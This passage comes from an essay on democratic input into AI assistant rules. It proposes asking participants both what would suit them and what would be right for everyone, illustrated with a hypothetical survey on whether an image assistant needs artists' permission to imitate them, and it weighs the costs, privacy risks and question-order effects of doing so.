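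Ovadya and colleagues put both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at level 1. OpenAI's survey seems to belong there too, since the company decided what to change. At this level, a developer can correct for a self-interested majority, but it can also ignore any answer that would cost it money. Moving to level 3 would stop the developer from ignoring such answers, but it would increase the danger from self-interested majorities, because a trade association has much more reason to organise its members for a binding vote than for a survey the company may ignore. Developers that give the public more power therefore have a greater need to know what participants stand to gain.

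### Asking two questions and recording the stake

A developer could ask everyone two separate questions: "What would suit you?" and "What would be right for everyone affected?" It would also ask what each person stood to gain or lose, and publish the answers to both questions, grouped by people with similar stakes.

Suppose the image company asks 100 people whether the assistant should need an artist's permission before imitating them. The table shows how many might say yes.

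| Group | It would suit me | It would be right for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 illustrators | 10 | 9 |
| 30 shop owners | 3 | 18 |
| 60 people with no special stake | 24 | 42 |
| All 100 | 37 | 69 |

The same people reject the rule by 63 to 37 on one question and support it by 69 to 31 on the other. A single question, such as "Should the assistant need permission?", could have produced either result, depending on how people understood it.

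The shop owners' answers are the most informative. At least 15 of them think the rule would be right even though it wouldn't suit them, which is hard to explain by self-interest. The illustrators' answers are less informative because their interest and their judgment mostly agree. Of the illustrators, 90% think the rule would be right, compared with 70% of people with no stake. This difference could come from bias or from knowing more about the harm. Answers from retired illustrators would help the company tell which.

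The company could then use the second column, especially the answers of people with no stake, to help judge whether artists should have a right to refuse. It could use the first to identify who would lose under the rule and might need compensation, and who should take part in negotiating the fee. For a choice that affects only the user, such as how formal the assistant sounds, the company may need only the first question.

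If raters make 10,000 comparisons at 30 seconds each, they work for about 83 hours. Asking a second question on every comparison would roughly double that. Asking it on one comparison in ten would add only about eight hours and would still show on which topics the two answers diverge.

Protecting privacy is harder. If a survey of 1,000 people includes only one illustrator, publishing results for illustrators would reveal that person's answers. The company could withhold results for very small groups, but those may be the people with the most to lose. Recruiting extra illustrators would protect them better, as long as the company reported illustrators' answers separately and kept the extra people from skewing the overall results.

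People could also misstate their interests, judgments or stakes, and honest people may fail to separate their interests from their judgments. In experiments by Mayer, Bell and Buchner, even an imaginary stake shifted people's moral answers, so the second question would reduce the influence of self-interest but not eliminate it.

The self-driving car surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan tested part of this design and showed that the same people can give different answers to the two questions in one sitting. But the surveys did not test whether a system trained on one set of answers would serve people better than a system trained on the other.

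A trial with a real assistant should also vary the order of the questions. Asking people first what would suit them may encourage them to defend it, as Fung feared, while asking first what is right may make them embarrassed to admit a selfish preference. The company could ask half of the participants each question first. If the shop owners who were asked about their own costs first were less likely to call the permission rule right, the company would know that the question had influenced their answers, and could ask it last.
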